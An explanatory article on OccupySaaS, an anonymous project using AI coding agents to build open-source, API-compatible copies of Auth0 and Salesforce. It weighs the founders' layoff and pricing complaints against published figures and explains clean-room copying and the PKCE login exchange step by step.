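# OccupySaaS: the open-source project that uses AI to copy Auth0 and Salesforce

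## What is OccupySaaS, and what is it copying?

OccupySaaS is an open-source project whose members use AI to write free copies of services that companies normally rent by subscription. It began in October 2026. The members are anonymous and describe themselves as laid-off software engineers. They have released ZeroAuthy, a copy of the login service Auth0, and SalesCompel, a copy of the customer-records service Salesforce. Anyone may download, run and change either program, but both are incomplete, and the group advises companies not to rely on them yet.

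OccupySaaS's members say they take none of the vendors' code. They copy what the services do, so that a customer could switch from the original to the copy. The project's home page, *They laid us off. We're rebuilding their SaaS* (2026), calls this a protest movement "written in code".

### Rented software

"SaaS" stands for software as a service. The vendor runs the program on its own servers, and customers use it over the internet for a subscription fee. The Government of British Columbia's *Software as a Service 101* gives Microsoft Teams, Netflix and Spotify as examples of SaaS, and contrasts it with software that people install on their own computers. Auth0 and Salesforce are less familiar because most people use them only at work or through another organization's website.

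A company that bought a boxed program in the 1990s had a working copy and could keep using it for years after the vendor raised its prices or lost interest. A company that rents software has no copy, so it loses the software when it stops paying.

Many vendors charge per seat, which means the customer pays a fee for each employee who has an account. At a hypothetical price of $50 per seat a month, a firm with 200 accounts pays $120,000 a year, and ten new hires add another $6,000. *OccupySaaS baut Auth0 und Salesforce nach* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, notes that some vendors bill by the login instead. Leaving a vendor is also expensive, because the customer has to move its data, retrain its staff and rewrite every program it had connected to the old service. The industry calls this lock-in, and OccupySaaS objects to it about as strongly as it does to the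 fees.

### APIs, SDKs and drop-in replacements

People use a rented service through its screens, while other programs use it through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests they can send to the service and the responses it returns. When a visitor fills in the "contact us" form on a company's website, the website can send Salesforce a request to create a contact with the visitor's name and email address, so no employee has to type them in. Salesforce then returns the number of the new record. Vendors publish documentation for these requests because a service is worth more to customers who can connect it to their other software.

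Vendors usually also publish SDKs (software development kits). An SDK is a library of ready-made code that builds the requests and reads the responses, so the customer's programmer can write a line or two instead of pages.

OccupySaaS's plan depends on the API. If a different server accepts the same requests and returns the same answers, the customer's existing programs keep working without changes. Programmers call such a copy a drop-in replacement, like a third-party ink cartridge that fits a brand-name printer. OccupySaaS holds its own work to this standard: "If your existing code doesn't work unchanged, it isn't done."

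### Auth0: logins

Auth0 handles logins for other companies' websites and apps. Okta, an American company, owns it. The general term is identity provider: a service that checks who a user is and passes the result to other applications. Someone who buys concert tickets online may use Auth0 without ever noticing the name. In a typical case the login goes like this:

1. The customer presses "log in", and the SDK inside the ticket shop's website sends her browser to a login page that Auth0 runs for the shop.
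2. She types her password there, and Auth0 checks it.
3. Auth0 sends her browser back to the shop with a short-lived code.
4. The shop's software exchanges the code for tokens, which are signed pieces of data recording who she is and how long the login lasts.
5. The shop checks the signature and shows her the tickets.

The shop never handles her password, which is a good part of what it pays for.

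To switch, the shop would install ZeroAuthy on its own server (self-hosting) and change one address in the SDK's settings from Auth0's server to the new one. According to OccupySaaS, the login then works with no change to the shop's code. The shop would still have to move its customers' accounts from Auth0 to ZeroAuthy.

Much of this exchange follows two open standards, OAuth 2.0 for granting access and OpenID Connect for logging in. Anyone may build on them, and Auth0's rivals do. Auth0 has also added its own requests, such as those for managing users and their roles, and a drop-in replacement has to match those too.

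### Salesforce: customer records

Salesforce sells CRM (customer relationship management) software, which stores records of a company's customers, contacts and sales. For example, a firm that supplies coffee machines to offices keeps an "account" for each client company and a "contact" for each person who works there, along with notes of calls and offers. If a salesperson falls ill, a colleague can open the account of a law firm that was about to order and see who to call and what price the salesperson had offered.

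SalesCompel can store accounts and contacts and answer simple queries about them. Cornelißen judges that too little for everyday work.

Customer records have no widely used open standard comparable to OAuth 2.0, so the builders have to follow Salesforce's own published API. That probably partly explains why ZeroAuthy is further along, though a login server is also a smaller thing to imitate than a system a sales department works in all day.

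### What the licence allows

By default, copyright law requires the author's permission to use code, even when anyone can read it online. An open-source licence gives that permission. Both programs carry the Apache License 2.0, which allows use, modification and commercial exploitation, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OccupySaaS* (2026). The vendors have the same permission, so Okta could sell ZeroAuthy's code if it kept the notices that the licence requires.

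"Free" here means free of licence fees. A company that self-hosts still pays for the servers, and for the people who look after them.

### October code, November news

The members made ZeroAuthy's code public on 14 October 2026 and SalesCompel's on 15 October. According to Cornelißen, the OpenID Foundation, which develops the OpenID Connect standard, added ZeroAuthy to its list of certified providers for three profiles of the standard on 18 October. The press seems not to have covered any of this for about three weeks.

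News of the project first spread informally. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026) found it through a post on the social network Mastodon and recommended it on his blog on 3 November, in *They laid us off. We're rebuilding their SaaS*. He expects people to build better things on top of such platforms once they are open.

The earliest press report appears to be Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt*, from 4 November. It described OccupySaaS as the latest example of a wider trend of cloning software with AI, and as a revolt by users tired of subscriptions and price rises. At about the same time, the members published ZeroAuthy's first release candidate, a version for final testing before the finished release. Le Monde Informatique dates the release candidate to 4 November and Cornelißen to 5 November, a difference that time zones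 could explain.

French coverage followed on 6 November, when Legouge (2026) reported in *« Ils nous ont licenciés, on reconstruit leurs logiciels »*, on the technology site Clubic, that the project had produced more than 150,000 lines of code in three weeks and that the results were still incomplete. The trade publication Le Monde Informatique published a longer and more reserved account on 10 November.

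General news outlets began covering the project on Sunday 22 November, when the Italian news agency ANSA and other Italian media ran the story. BornCity's *OccupySaaS* (2026), published on a German technology site that evening, drew on the Italian reports. On 23 November, Cornelißen's article appeared in Germany, and Delacroix's *Occupy Saas* (2026), an explainer for the business site Journal de l'Économie, appeared in France.

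The late-November wave of coverage does not seem to have followed a new release, since Cornelißen was still describing the release candidate from the start of the month. Tom's Hardware had led with subscription fatigue, but the Italian stories led with people who had lost their jobs to AI and were now using it against the software industry. Zazoom's *OccupySaas gli sviluppatori licenziati dall’IA occupano i software* (2026), which reproduces the opening of a report from the newspaper site Quotidiano.net, compared the project to protests against American data centres and to students jeering at visiting speakers who talked about AI. Avico (2026), in *OccupySaaS, sviluppatori licenziati a causa dell'IA ricreano i programmi*, made the same comparison the next day. That framing spreads more easily than a story about login servers, but it depends on the claim that the founders lost their jobs to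 AI, which nobody outside the group has confirmed.

### The Occupy theme and the list of targets

The "Occupy" in the project's name comes from Occupy Wall Street, a protest against economic inequality that began on 17 September 2011, when demonstrators set up camp in Zuccotti Park in New York's financial district. The movement had no leaders and made decisions in open assemblies. It spread to hundreds of cities before the authorities cleared the park on 15 November. Its slogan, "We are the 99%", contrasted most of the population with the richest one per cent.

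The members of OccupySaaS ask who cloud software really works for, as the protesters asked of the economy. Their page's section on ZeroAuthy and SalesCompel has the heading "Two towers occupied". They urge readers to "Fork the 1%". A fork is a copy of open-source code that somebody develops separately. They change "We are the 99%" to "We are the 1,000,000", after their own unsourced count of laid-off engineers. A timeline on the page starts with the camp in Zuccotti Park, continues through the technology layoffs of 2022 to 2025, and ends with the two releases of October 2026.

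The analogy is loose in one respect. The campers of 2011 took up space that somebody else wanted back. Okta and Salesforce have lost no space and go on running and billing as before. A category of software is "occupied", in the project's sense, when the members have published some code for it, and they label both of their programs "early". Their "occupation map" has seven categories:

| Category | Status | What such software does | What the members want from a copy |
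|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and login | Occupied (ZeroAuthy) | Checks who users are | Logins compatible with Auth0 |
| CRM | Occupied (SalesCompel) | Stores customers, contacts and sales | Records and an API compatible with Salesforce |
| Documents and wikis | Proposed | Gives a team shared pages for what it knows | No paid seat needed to reach one's own writing |
| Issue tracking | Proposed | Lists bugs and tasks and who is working on them | A compatible API, so that existing connections keep working |
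| Feature flags | Proposed | Switches a new feature on or off for chosen users without a new release | Flags that work with existing SDKs and run beside a company's own services |
| Observability | Proposed | Collects logs and measurements that help engineers find faults | No charge per gigabyte of data |
| Customer support | Proposed | Provides a help desk, a shared inbox and help pages | No charge per support worker |

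The map names no vendor for any of the five proposals, and the members say the categories are open for discussion and are not commitments. Anyone can suggest another by opening an issue, a public request, on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The members invite people to "bring a spec, a use case, or a grudge". Programmers use issue tracking, feature flags and observability tools in their own jobs, which fits the members' statement that they are starting with invoices they have seen from the inside.

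Visitors can help by writing code, turning public documentation into specifications (the written descriptions of behaviour that the AI works from), or running the programs against their real SDKs and reporting what breaks. Those with less time can tell their finance director what the company pays per seat. The project also has a Discord server and a donation link. BornCity counts three donation platforms, and donors on all of them don't know the names of the people receiving their money.

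## Who is behind it, and do their complaints hold up?

The anonymous members of OccupySaaS say they are former tech employees who lost their jobs between 2024 and 2026, according to ANSA, as cited by Delacroix. Le Monde Informatique notes that they don't name their former employers or say why they left, so nothing public shows that any of them worked for Okta or Salesforce.

The slogan, "They laid us off. We're rebuilding their SaaS", suggests that the companies that laid people off also own the software being copied, and BornCity read it that way. But "they" could equally mean the industry as a whole. A former Okta engineer on the project would have good reason to keep quiet about having worked there. The project bars contributors from using confidential knowledge from an old job, and Okta's lawyers would want to know whether an ex-employee copying Auth0 had followed that rule.

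Delacroix thinks the members' anonymity protects them from lawsuits, and mentions unnamed observers who suspect a marketing stunt. The members give the code away and ask for donations, so it is hard to see what they would be marketing, but nobody can rule out a stunt while they stay anonymous.

### One account and its agents

The project's code is better evidence of who is behind it than its slogans. GitHub shows everyone the commits of a public project. A commit is one recorded change to the code, from a corrected typo to a thousand new lines, and it carries its author's name. Cornelißen found that about 1,200 of ZeroAuthy's nearly 1,300 commits came from a single account. Another 66 had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as their author, which leaves perhaps thirty for everyone else. Cornelißen concludes that the collective is, for now, mainly one person with AI agents and a handful of helpers.

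This looks incompatible with Legouge's statement 17 days earlier that Claude had co-signed nearly two thirds of the changes. Two thirds of 1,300 is about 870, not 66.

Both counts can be right because they refer to different parts of a commit. Git, the program that records commits, gives each one a single author field. A second contributor appears only in the commit message, on a line that begins "Co-authored-by". If a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write a change and commit it from the programmer's own account, the author field names the programmer and the co-author line names Claude. Claude Code and several similar tools add that line by default, according to a discussion on the Python developers' forum, *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?* Another discussion there, *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, includes a commit from March 2026 with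 the roles reversed, with an AI agent in the author field and a human as co-author.

So Cornelißen's 66 commits are probably those Claude saved under its own name, while Legouge's two thirds are mostly commits from the main account with Claude's line at the bottom of the message. Legouge's figure may also cover SalesCompel, which Cornelißen's does not.

The AI's real share of the code could be well above two thirds. Programmers on the same forum describe two easy ways to keep the line out of commit messages (tell the agent not to save commits itself, or filter the messages automatically), so a commit without it may still be the AI's work. Legouge's 150,000 lines in three weeks, about 7,000 a day, also suggest a higher share. Nobody types that much, and one person would struggle even to read it, although the members promise a human review before any change joins the main code.

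Several people could share one account, and someone who writes specifications or tests a release may not appear in the commits. Still, Cornelißen's reading, that one person is behind the account, is the simplest, and it fits poorly with "We are the 1,000,000". It also matters for the method, which requires the people who write the specifications to stay separate from those who supervise the building, and for any company that would depend on whoever holds the account.

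### Laid off, or replaced by AI?

Avico and Delacroix both state as fact that AI cost the members their jobs. BornCity and Cornelißen are more careful and attribute this claim to the members. But on the project's home page, the members write only that they were laid off. Their timeline gives no cause for the tech layoffs, and the page describes AI as the tool they build with. Delacroix also writes that algorithms replaced the million engineers, whereas the members write that these engineers "were let go while the platforms kept growing".

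The members may have told ANSA more than they put on their page. Or people may have embellished the story as they retold it, because engineers who use AI against the software industry are more newsworthy if they lost their own jobs to AI.

"Because of AI" can mean several things. An employer may have an AI do the work of the people it dismisses. It may also cut jobs to pay for AI. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) describes Meta's decision to lay off 8,000 workers this way, saying that the savings offset the company's AI investments and that Meta might move another 7,000 people into AI-related roles. Or the employer may have wanted the cuts anyway and be using AI as the excuse, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called "AI washing", according to BornCity. Without the employers' names, nobody can tell which of these, if any, happened to the members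 of OccupySaaS.

### A million engineers

The members give no source for the million, and neither BornCity nor Cornelißen could find one. The nearest thing to a published total comes from Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, which the startup founder Roger Lee has kept since 2020. It counts employees of tech companies who lost their jobs in layoffs. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), on the blog of an engineers' association, gives the tracker's totals for 2022 and 2023, and NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives the later ones:

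| Year | Tech employees laid off | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 164,969 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 427,651 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 580,573 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 703,122 |
| 2026, first months | more than 92,000 | about 795,000 |

*Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that a different tracker, TrueUp, had counted 196,349 layoffs for 2026 by 23 October, including cuts that companies had announced but not yet made. If that number replaces the last row of the table, the total comes to about 900,000. Mixing two trackers is crude, but this is about the highest total the published counts allow, and it is not far off a million.

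The true number could be higher, since the tracker may never include small layoffs that the press doesn't cover. Lee asks readers to report anything it has missed. At the start of January 2023, *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster* (Morris, 2023) gave the tracker's figure for 2022 as 153,160. That figure later rose by almost 12,000, presumably as late reports came in.

So it is believable that a million tech employees have been laid off since 2022, but the members wrote "engineers". The trackers count everyone on a tech company's payroll, including recruiters, salespeople and office managers. If a third of the 900,000 were engineers (an assumption to show the scale), the number would be 300,000. Even if all of them were engineers, the trackers would have to have missed another 100,000 for the total to reach a million. The trackers also count layoffs rather than unemployed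 people, so an engineer who lost one job in 2023 and the next in 2025 can appear twice, and one who found new work within a month still appears once.

None of the counts is reliable enough to establish the number of layoffs to the nearest hundred thousand. In a headline, IEEE ComSoc put 2025 layoffs at 184,000 by late October, about 50% more than Layoffs.fyi counted for the whole year.

The grievance is better supported than the number used to express it. Things have been getting worse for tech workers, while most other employees were safer in 2026 than the year before. The American firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the technology industry's cuts at 178,450 for January to November 2026, more than any other industry's and 16% above the same months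 of 2025. Cuts across all industries fell by 41% over the same period. Fortune (2026) gives about 154,000 technology cuts for all of 2025 and nearly 134,000 for 2024.

As the members complain, companies have also cut jobs while their business was growing. IEEE ComSoc's blog ran a headline about big technology companies laying people off despite strong earnings and revenue growth. Both vendors OccupySaaS has picked have had layoffs. Salesforce cut 10% of its workforce in January 2023, according to Fortune (2023), and Okta cut about 400 jobs, roughly 7% of its staff, in February 2024.

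### How many of the cuts were due to AI?

Challenger also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. According to Fortune, employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, which brought the total since 2023 to 71,825. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, reports 142,393 such cuts for January to November 2026. That is 21% of all cuts announced in those months and brings the total since 2023 to 214,218.

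These figures cover every industry and every kind of job. Even if all 214,218 people had been software engineers, they would make up only about a fifth of the members' figure of one million. Through 2025, where the members' own timeline of layoffs ends, the figure is 71,825, or about 7%. Delacroix read the million as people replaced by AI, which is far more than employers have reported. Some of the recent growth is also in other industries. In November 2026 employers attributed 28% of cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said insurers and consumer products makers were now citing it too.

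It is unclear how far to believe employers who blame AI for layoffs. Reorganizing around AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people in the pandemic, and Fortune gives both as causes of the 2025 tech cuts. In October 2026, Human Resources Director, which published *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), found that labour data did not support the employers' claims. Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-data company, told the publication that a credible plan has to name the work that AI changes. The technologist Anil Dash, in *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (2026), denies that these workers were laid off because AI now does their jobs. Layoffs.fyi's totals for 2023 to 2025 support his half-million figure, adding up to about 538,000. IEEE ComSoc, however, links about 27% of the layoffs it counted in 2025 to AI replacing workers, which would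 be some 50,000 people.

Dash was writing in January 2026, before most of the cuts that employers have blamed on AI, so his flat denial may be out of date. Layoff counts also miss companies that use AI instead of hiring more junior programmers. CFi.CN mentions research that found people early in their careers are harder hit, as well as several studies that have found no mass unemployment from AI so far.

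### Paying by the seat

The members' second complaint is that per-seat pricing is "a tax on growth", because every new employee, intern or contractor adds to the bill. As a description of Salesforce this is fair. In August 2025 the company raised the list price of its Enterprise edition, a version for larger sales teams, from $165 to $175 per user a month. At that price one seat costs $2,100 a year:

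| Employees with a seat | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $8,750 | $105,000 |
| 500 | $87,500 | $1,050,000 |

A customer with ten times as many users pays ten times as much, although storing ten times as many contacts costs Salesforce far less than ten times as much. The price rise alone would have cost the firm with 500 seats another $60,000 a year. In practice, large customers negotiate discounts, and not every employee needs a seat. The coffee-machine supplier needs seats for its salespeople and support staff, but probably not for its technicians. If only 120 of its 500 employees used Salesforce, it would pay $252,000 a year.

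"Tax" is a loaded word for per-user pricing. A firm of five pays $10,500 a year, a hundredth of what a firm of 500 pays for the same software. If the vendor charged a flat fee instead, it would have to set the fee too high for the small firm or give the large one a bargain. Self-hosting is close to a flat fee, since somebody has to look after the server whether it has five users or 500. The members' complaint applies mainly to growing companies, and those that stay small might not share it.

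It fits Auth0 much less well. Auth0 has long priced its plans mainly by monthly active users, meaning the people who log in at least once during a month. For the ticket shop those are concert-goers. If the shop goes from 50 employees to 500 and sells no more tickets than before, its Auth0 bill stays about where it was. If it keeps its 50 employees and a popular band announces a tour, the bill can go up sharply. (Okta sells a separate product for the logins of a company's own staff, where a price per employee is usual, but that is not the one ZeroAuthy copies.)

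The complaint is easier to defend if it covers any price that rises with use, which seems to be what the members dislike. A shop pays for each customer who logs in, including those who only look at the seating plan and buy nothing, so its bill grows with its audience even when its income does not. In their list of future targets, the members also object to monitoring tools that charge per gigabyte of data. But "every hire, every intern, every contractor" is wrong about Auth0, the target on which they have made the most progress.

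They also complain of "surprise price hikes". Salesforce's 2025 increase was not much of a surprise, because the company had announced it in June. Other vendors have treated customers worse. SyneRyder, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, was paying about $100 a year for Harvest, a time-tracking service. The new price was two and a half times as high for a more restricted plan, and keeping the old features would have cost $20,000 a year. SyneRyder downloaded the data and had Claude build a full copy in one evening, for less than the old subscription cost per year. This is one anonymous customer's experience. The copy had to serve only one user, a time tracker is simple compared with a CRM, and SyneRyder was able to export the data.

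### What keeps customers from leaving

Most companies cannot leave a vendor in an evening, and vendors who know this can raise prices further. OccupySaaS's members blame "proprietary APIs, export walls and surprise price hikes" for keeping customers captive. Proprietary APIs and export walls are real obstacles to leaving, but price rises are more a result of lock-in than a cause of it. The members also leave out other obstacles.

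The records themselves are often easy to move, since a customer can usually download its contacts as a file. But the coffee-machine supplier may export every account and still lose the links between a client, its service contract and four years of phone notes, unless somebody rebuilds them in the new system. Logins can also be hard to move. A login service should store only a scrambled form of each password (a hash), which nobody can easily turn back into the original. If the old vendor hands over the hashes and the new system can read them, customers can log in as before. Otherwise the shop has to ask every customer to choose a new password, and some won't do it.

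A company may also have connected other programs to its CRM, such as its website's contact form, invoicing software and newsletter tool. If it switched to a different CRM, a programmer would have to rewrite each connection. A drop-in replacement removes this part of lock-in, at least for the requests it supports.

For Salesforce it may not be the largest part. Customers also write programs inside Salesforce in Apex, its own programming language, and set up automatic procedures with a tool called Flow. The supplier might have one that holds back any offer with a discount above 20% until a manager approves it. Such a procedure runs only on Salesforce's servers. Le Monde Informatique reports that the first version of SalesCompel leaves out Apex, Flow and custom screens, and that customers who move still have to deal with their customizations, automations and third-party extensions. A company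 that has spent ten years adapting Salesforce to its own habits could move its website form to the copy, but not those adaptations.

A company that switches also has to consider its auditors and its employees, who know how to use the existing product. A bank or a hospital may have chosen a login service largely because it meets regulators' requirements, and a compatible API doesn't help a replacement meet them.

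Vendors create some lock-in through export walls, but much of it grows out of the customer's own use of the product. Each automation that saves the supplier an hour a week is one more thing it would have to rebuild if it left. Using a vendor's API adds to lock-in in the same way. In April 2026, Simon Willison published an argument on his weblog that APIs are becoming a selling point because customers want their AI agents to work inside the services they pay for, and that an API might decide which of several similar products wins. If that is right, vendors have a reason to open their APIs further, which partly answers the members' complaint. But customers would then connect more of their work to those APIs and find it harder to switch to a product that doesn't match them. Fully documenting an API also makes the product easier to copy.

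### What the subscription pays for

Vendors can make a good case for renting software. Customers avoid a large upfront payment and don't need their own servers, and every user gets each fix the day the vendor installs it. A vendor that depends on subscriptions also has to keep the product working to keep getting paid, whereas a company that sold boxed software earned nothing from fixing it after the sale, except a better chance of selling the next version.

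This matters a lot for a login service. Cornelißen thinks the question of who will fix such a server's security holes in three years, pay for an audit, and answer the phone at night is more important than whether the server works today. Auth0's customers pay Okta to do these things and know how to reach it.

But that defence assumes that dissatisfied customers can leave. If switching would take a year of work, they will renew even after a bad year, and the vendor can let the product get worse or raise the price before it loses anyone. Of the three complaints, the vendors' case is therefore weakest against lock-in, which applies to both services however they charge.

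## How can AI copy a service whose code nobody outside can see?

Customers of Auth0 and Salesforce never receive the programs themselves, so they have no program files to take apart, as Tom's Hardware points out. But they can see every request they send and every answer the server returns, and the vendors document both in detail. A programmer who knows which answer belongs to which request can write a different server that gives the same answers, without knowing how the original code produces them.

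Programmers worked this way long before there was any rented software.

### The IBM PC and the first clean rooms

According to BornCity, OccupySaaS's members say their model is Phoenix Technologies' IBM-compatible BIOS from 1984. A BIOS (basic input/output system) is a small program on a chip that starts a PC and lets other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had built its PC mostly from parts anyone could buy, but the BIOS was its own. Much of the software written for the IBM PC would not run on a rival's machine without a compatible BIOS, so rivals needed a drop-in replacement.

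IBM printed the full code of its BIOS in a technical manual but held the copyright, so a programmer who had read it would have had trouble proving that he hadn't copied it. Compaq, and later Phoenix, therefore split the work between two groups. One studied IBM's BIOS and described what each function had to do. The other, made up of programmers who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new BIOS from that description. By the usual account, Phoenix gave the programming to someone who had worked with a Texas Instruments processor and had never programmed the Intel chip in the PC. The "clean room" is where the second group works, with access only to the description.

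OccupySaaS has less information to work from than Phoenix had. Phoenix's readers could look up in the listing what IBM's program did in an unusual case, while the people who write a specification for ZeroAuthy have to work it out from the documentation or by experiment. But because they never see the original code, they don't have to keep it from the builders.

### The five steps

The project's home page sets out the method:

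1. **Read.** The members turn public API references, open standards and the behaviour of published SDKs into a written specification.
2. **Separate.** Those who write the specification do not build from it. Each project has a file of rules called `CLEAN_ROOM.md`, and the members record the origin of every reference and every fixture (a saved example, such as a request with its expected answer, for use in tests).
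3. **Build.** AI coding agents work "from the spec alone". They write the API contract first, in a file called `openapi.yaml`, then the code and then the tests. A human reviews each change before it joins the main code.
4. **Test.** The members run the vendor's own SDKs against the copy.
5. **Release.** They publish the code under the Apache License 2.0, in a form that anyone can self-host with a choice of databases.

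They also list what may enter the clean room:

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Public API documentation | Leaked or proprietary source code |
| Open standards | Decompiled programs |
| The behaviour of public SDKs | Confidential information from former employers |
| Results of black-box tests | Copied interface artwork and trademarks |

In a black-box test, somebody sends requests to the real service and notes the answers without looking inside.

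The contract in the third step uses OpenAPI, a standard format for listing each request a server accepts, the parameters it may contain and the form of the answer. Software can automatically check answers against an OpenAPI file, which makes the file a good starting point for agents. Auth0 already uses this format to describe its Management API, which handles requests for managing users and roles. According to API Evangelist's *Auth0*, that description contains 221 paths (addresses for requests) and 2,567 schemas (definitions of data).

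auth0-mock's *api* (2026), the documentation of an unrelated program that imitates Auth0 for testing, shows how far such a file goes. Its developers removed all of Auth0's explanatory text and kept only the paths, methods, parameters and data shapes. That is enough for their program to recognize a request and check its form. ZeroAuthy's builders may have started from the same file or written their own from the reference pages. The reading itself is quick work for an agent, because Auth0 offers its documentation as plain text with an index for language models.

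A contract leaves out most of the rules, though. For example, it can require that a request to change a user's email address include the new address, but the specification also has to cover whether the user must confirm it before the change takes effect.

The agents write their code and tests from the same specification, so if a spec writer has misread a rule, the agents will build the mistake and write a test that the faulty code passes. The fourth step is the better check because Auth0's own engineers wrote the SDKs.

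### One login, message by message

Suppose the ticket shop's website is a program that runs in the customer's browser. Anyone can read its code, so the shop can't hide a permanent password in it. Instead, the program creates a new secret for every login, using a method called PKCE (pronounced "pixy"). *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) defines PKCE as an addition to OAuth 2.0.

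PKCE is designed to stop a particular kind of theft. On a phone, a malicious app can register to open the same kind of address as the real app and intercept the short-lived code that the identity server sends back. Sakimura and colleagues say that people had observed this attack in practice. With PKCE, the stolen code is useless to anyone who doesn't also have a secret held by the real app.

The secret is called the verifier. The SDK draws 32 random bytes and writes them as 43 characters. From these it calculates a second value, the challenge:

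**challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier))**

SHA-256 turns any text into 32 bytes that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to get from the result back to the text. BASE64URL writes bytes as letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, which can safely travel in a web address. The standard includes sample values for programmers to check their work against:

| Stage | Sample value |
|---|---|
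| Random bytes | 116, 24, 223, 180, … (32 in all) |
| Verifier | `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk` |
| SHA-256 of the verifier | 19, 211, 30, 150, … (32 in all) |
| Challenge | `E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM` |

The first four characters of the verifier are easy to check by hand. In binary, 116, 24 and 223 are 01110100, 00011000 and 11011111. Splitting these digits into groups of six gives 011101, 000001, 100011 and 011111, or 29, 1, 35 and 31. In an alphabet that numbers A to Z from 0 to 25 and a to z from 26 to 51, these are d, B, j and f.

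Auth0's *Add Login Using the Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* uses the same sample challenge. With its parameters, the customer's login consists of these messages:

| | From and to | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application to identity server, through the browser | Request to `/authorize` with `response_type=code`, the shop's `client_id`, the return address (`redirect_uri`), `scope=openid profile`, `state=xyzABC123`, `code_challenge=E9Melhoa2…` and `code_challenge_method=S256` |
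| 2 | Identity server to browser | The login page |
| 3 | Browser to identity server | The customer's email address and password |
| 4 | Identity server to application, through the browser | A redirect to the return address, with a one-time `code` and `state=xyzABC123` |
| 5 | Application to identity server | Request to `/oauth/token` with `grant_type=authorization_code`, the `client_id`, the `code`, the `redirect_uri` and `code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4…` |
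| 6 | Identity server to application | `id_token`, `access_token`, `token_type=Bearer` and `expires_in=86400` |

When the server issues the code in message 4, it stores the challenge alongside the code. When message 5 arrives, the server applies the formula to the verifier and compares the result with the stored challenge. If they match, it sends the tokens. Otherwise it must return the error `invalid_grant`. A thief who intercepted the code would also need the verifier, which the application does not send until message 5. Reading message 1 as well would give the thief the challenge, but the thief could not calculate the verifier from it.

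The `state` value lets the application check that the answer belongs to a login it started. The ID token contains the facts about the customer. The application can use the access token to request data on her behalf, in this example for 86,400 seconds (one day).

Auth0's *Authorization Code Flow with Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE)* divides the same login into 11 steps. In three of them, the SDK creates the verifier and challenge, sends the browser to the server, and later sends the code and verifier. ZeroAuthy has to reproduce the four steps that Auth0's server performs: bringing up the login page, storing the challenge and issuing a code, checking the verifier, and sending the tokens.

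### Why changing one address is enough

Auth0's SDK for browser applications needs three settings: the server's domain, the client ID that identifies the shop's application, and the return address. The SDK builds the address of each request by adding `/authorize` or `/oauth/token` to the domain. It does not check whether Okta runs the server at that domain.

So if the shop replaces Auth0's domain with its own ZeroAuthy server's, messages 1 and 5 go there instead. ZeroAuthy stores `E9Melhoa2…`, receives `dBjftJeZ4…`, and applies a formula anybody can look up in the standard. It gets the same 43 characters Auth0 would have, and the login succeeds.

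The signature on the ID token is no obstacle either, because ZeroAuthy can sign with its own key as long as it publishes the matching public key where Auth0's SDK looks for it. A server signs a token with a private key, and others check the signature with the public key. Auth0's Python SDK looks up the public key by its identifier and then uses it to check the token.

Outside its code, the shop still has to register its application and return address in ZeroAuthy, and presumably either carry over the old client ID or change that setting too. Customers logged in on the day of the switch hold tokens that Auth0 issued, so they will probably have to log in again.

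### What would make an SDK reject the copy?

After message 6, the SDK decodes the ID token and checks its fields. Under Auth0's *Validate ID Tokens*, an application must reject a token that fails any of the checks. They are strict enough to expose small differences between the original and a copy:

| Mistake in the copy | Result |
|---|---|
| It hashes the original 32 bytes instead of the 43 characters | The values never match, and every login ends in `invalid_grant` |
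| It leaves out the slash at the end of its own address in the issuer field (`iss`) | The browser SDK reports an issuer mismatch, because it compares the exact text |
| It puts something other than the client ID in the audience field (`aud`) | The SDK reports an audience mismatch |
| It leaves out the nonce | The browser SDK reports that the nonce is missing |

The nonce is a random value that the SDK adds to message 1 and looks for in the ID token, so that nobody can pass off an old token as a new one.

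Programmers run into these errors with the real Auth0 as well. In *Audience (aud) claim mismatch in the ID token*, a discussion on Auth0's forum, a developer had moved to a new version of the PHP SDK, which rejected a token whose audience field contained two other addresses instead of the client ID. A separate checking tool had accepted the same token. In *Nonce (nonce) claim must be a string present in the ID token*, developers had trouble with automated tests that fetched tokens directly instead of through the login page. One blamed a change that seemed to rule out his testing tool. Both cases suggest a problem for OccupySaaS, because Auth0 can make its SDKs stricter at any time, and a copy that works with today's version may fail with the next.

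ZeroAuthy's compatibility notes, which Cornelißen cites, list at least seven Auth0 tools that work with ZeroAuthy unchanged, including two command-line tools and SDKs for browser applications, servers and Microsoft's .NET platform. This is the project's own claim, but the SDKs are public, so anyone can repeat the tests. The number slightly overstates the variety, because Auth0's SDK for the React framework is built on its general browser SDK, and a login through either tests much the same exchange.

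These tests are good at finding valid requests that the copy rejects, but much worse at finding invalid ones that it accepts. Because an SDK always sends the right verifier, every ordinary SDK login would still succeed if ZeroAuthy skipped the comparison and gave tokens to anyone with a valid code. That mistake would allow the theft that PKCE prevents. To find it, a tester has to send a wrong verifier and check that the server returns `invalid_grant`.

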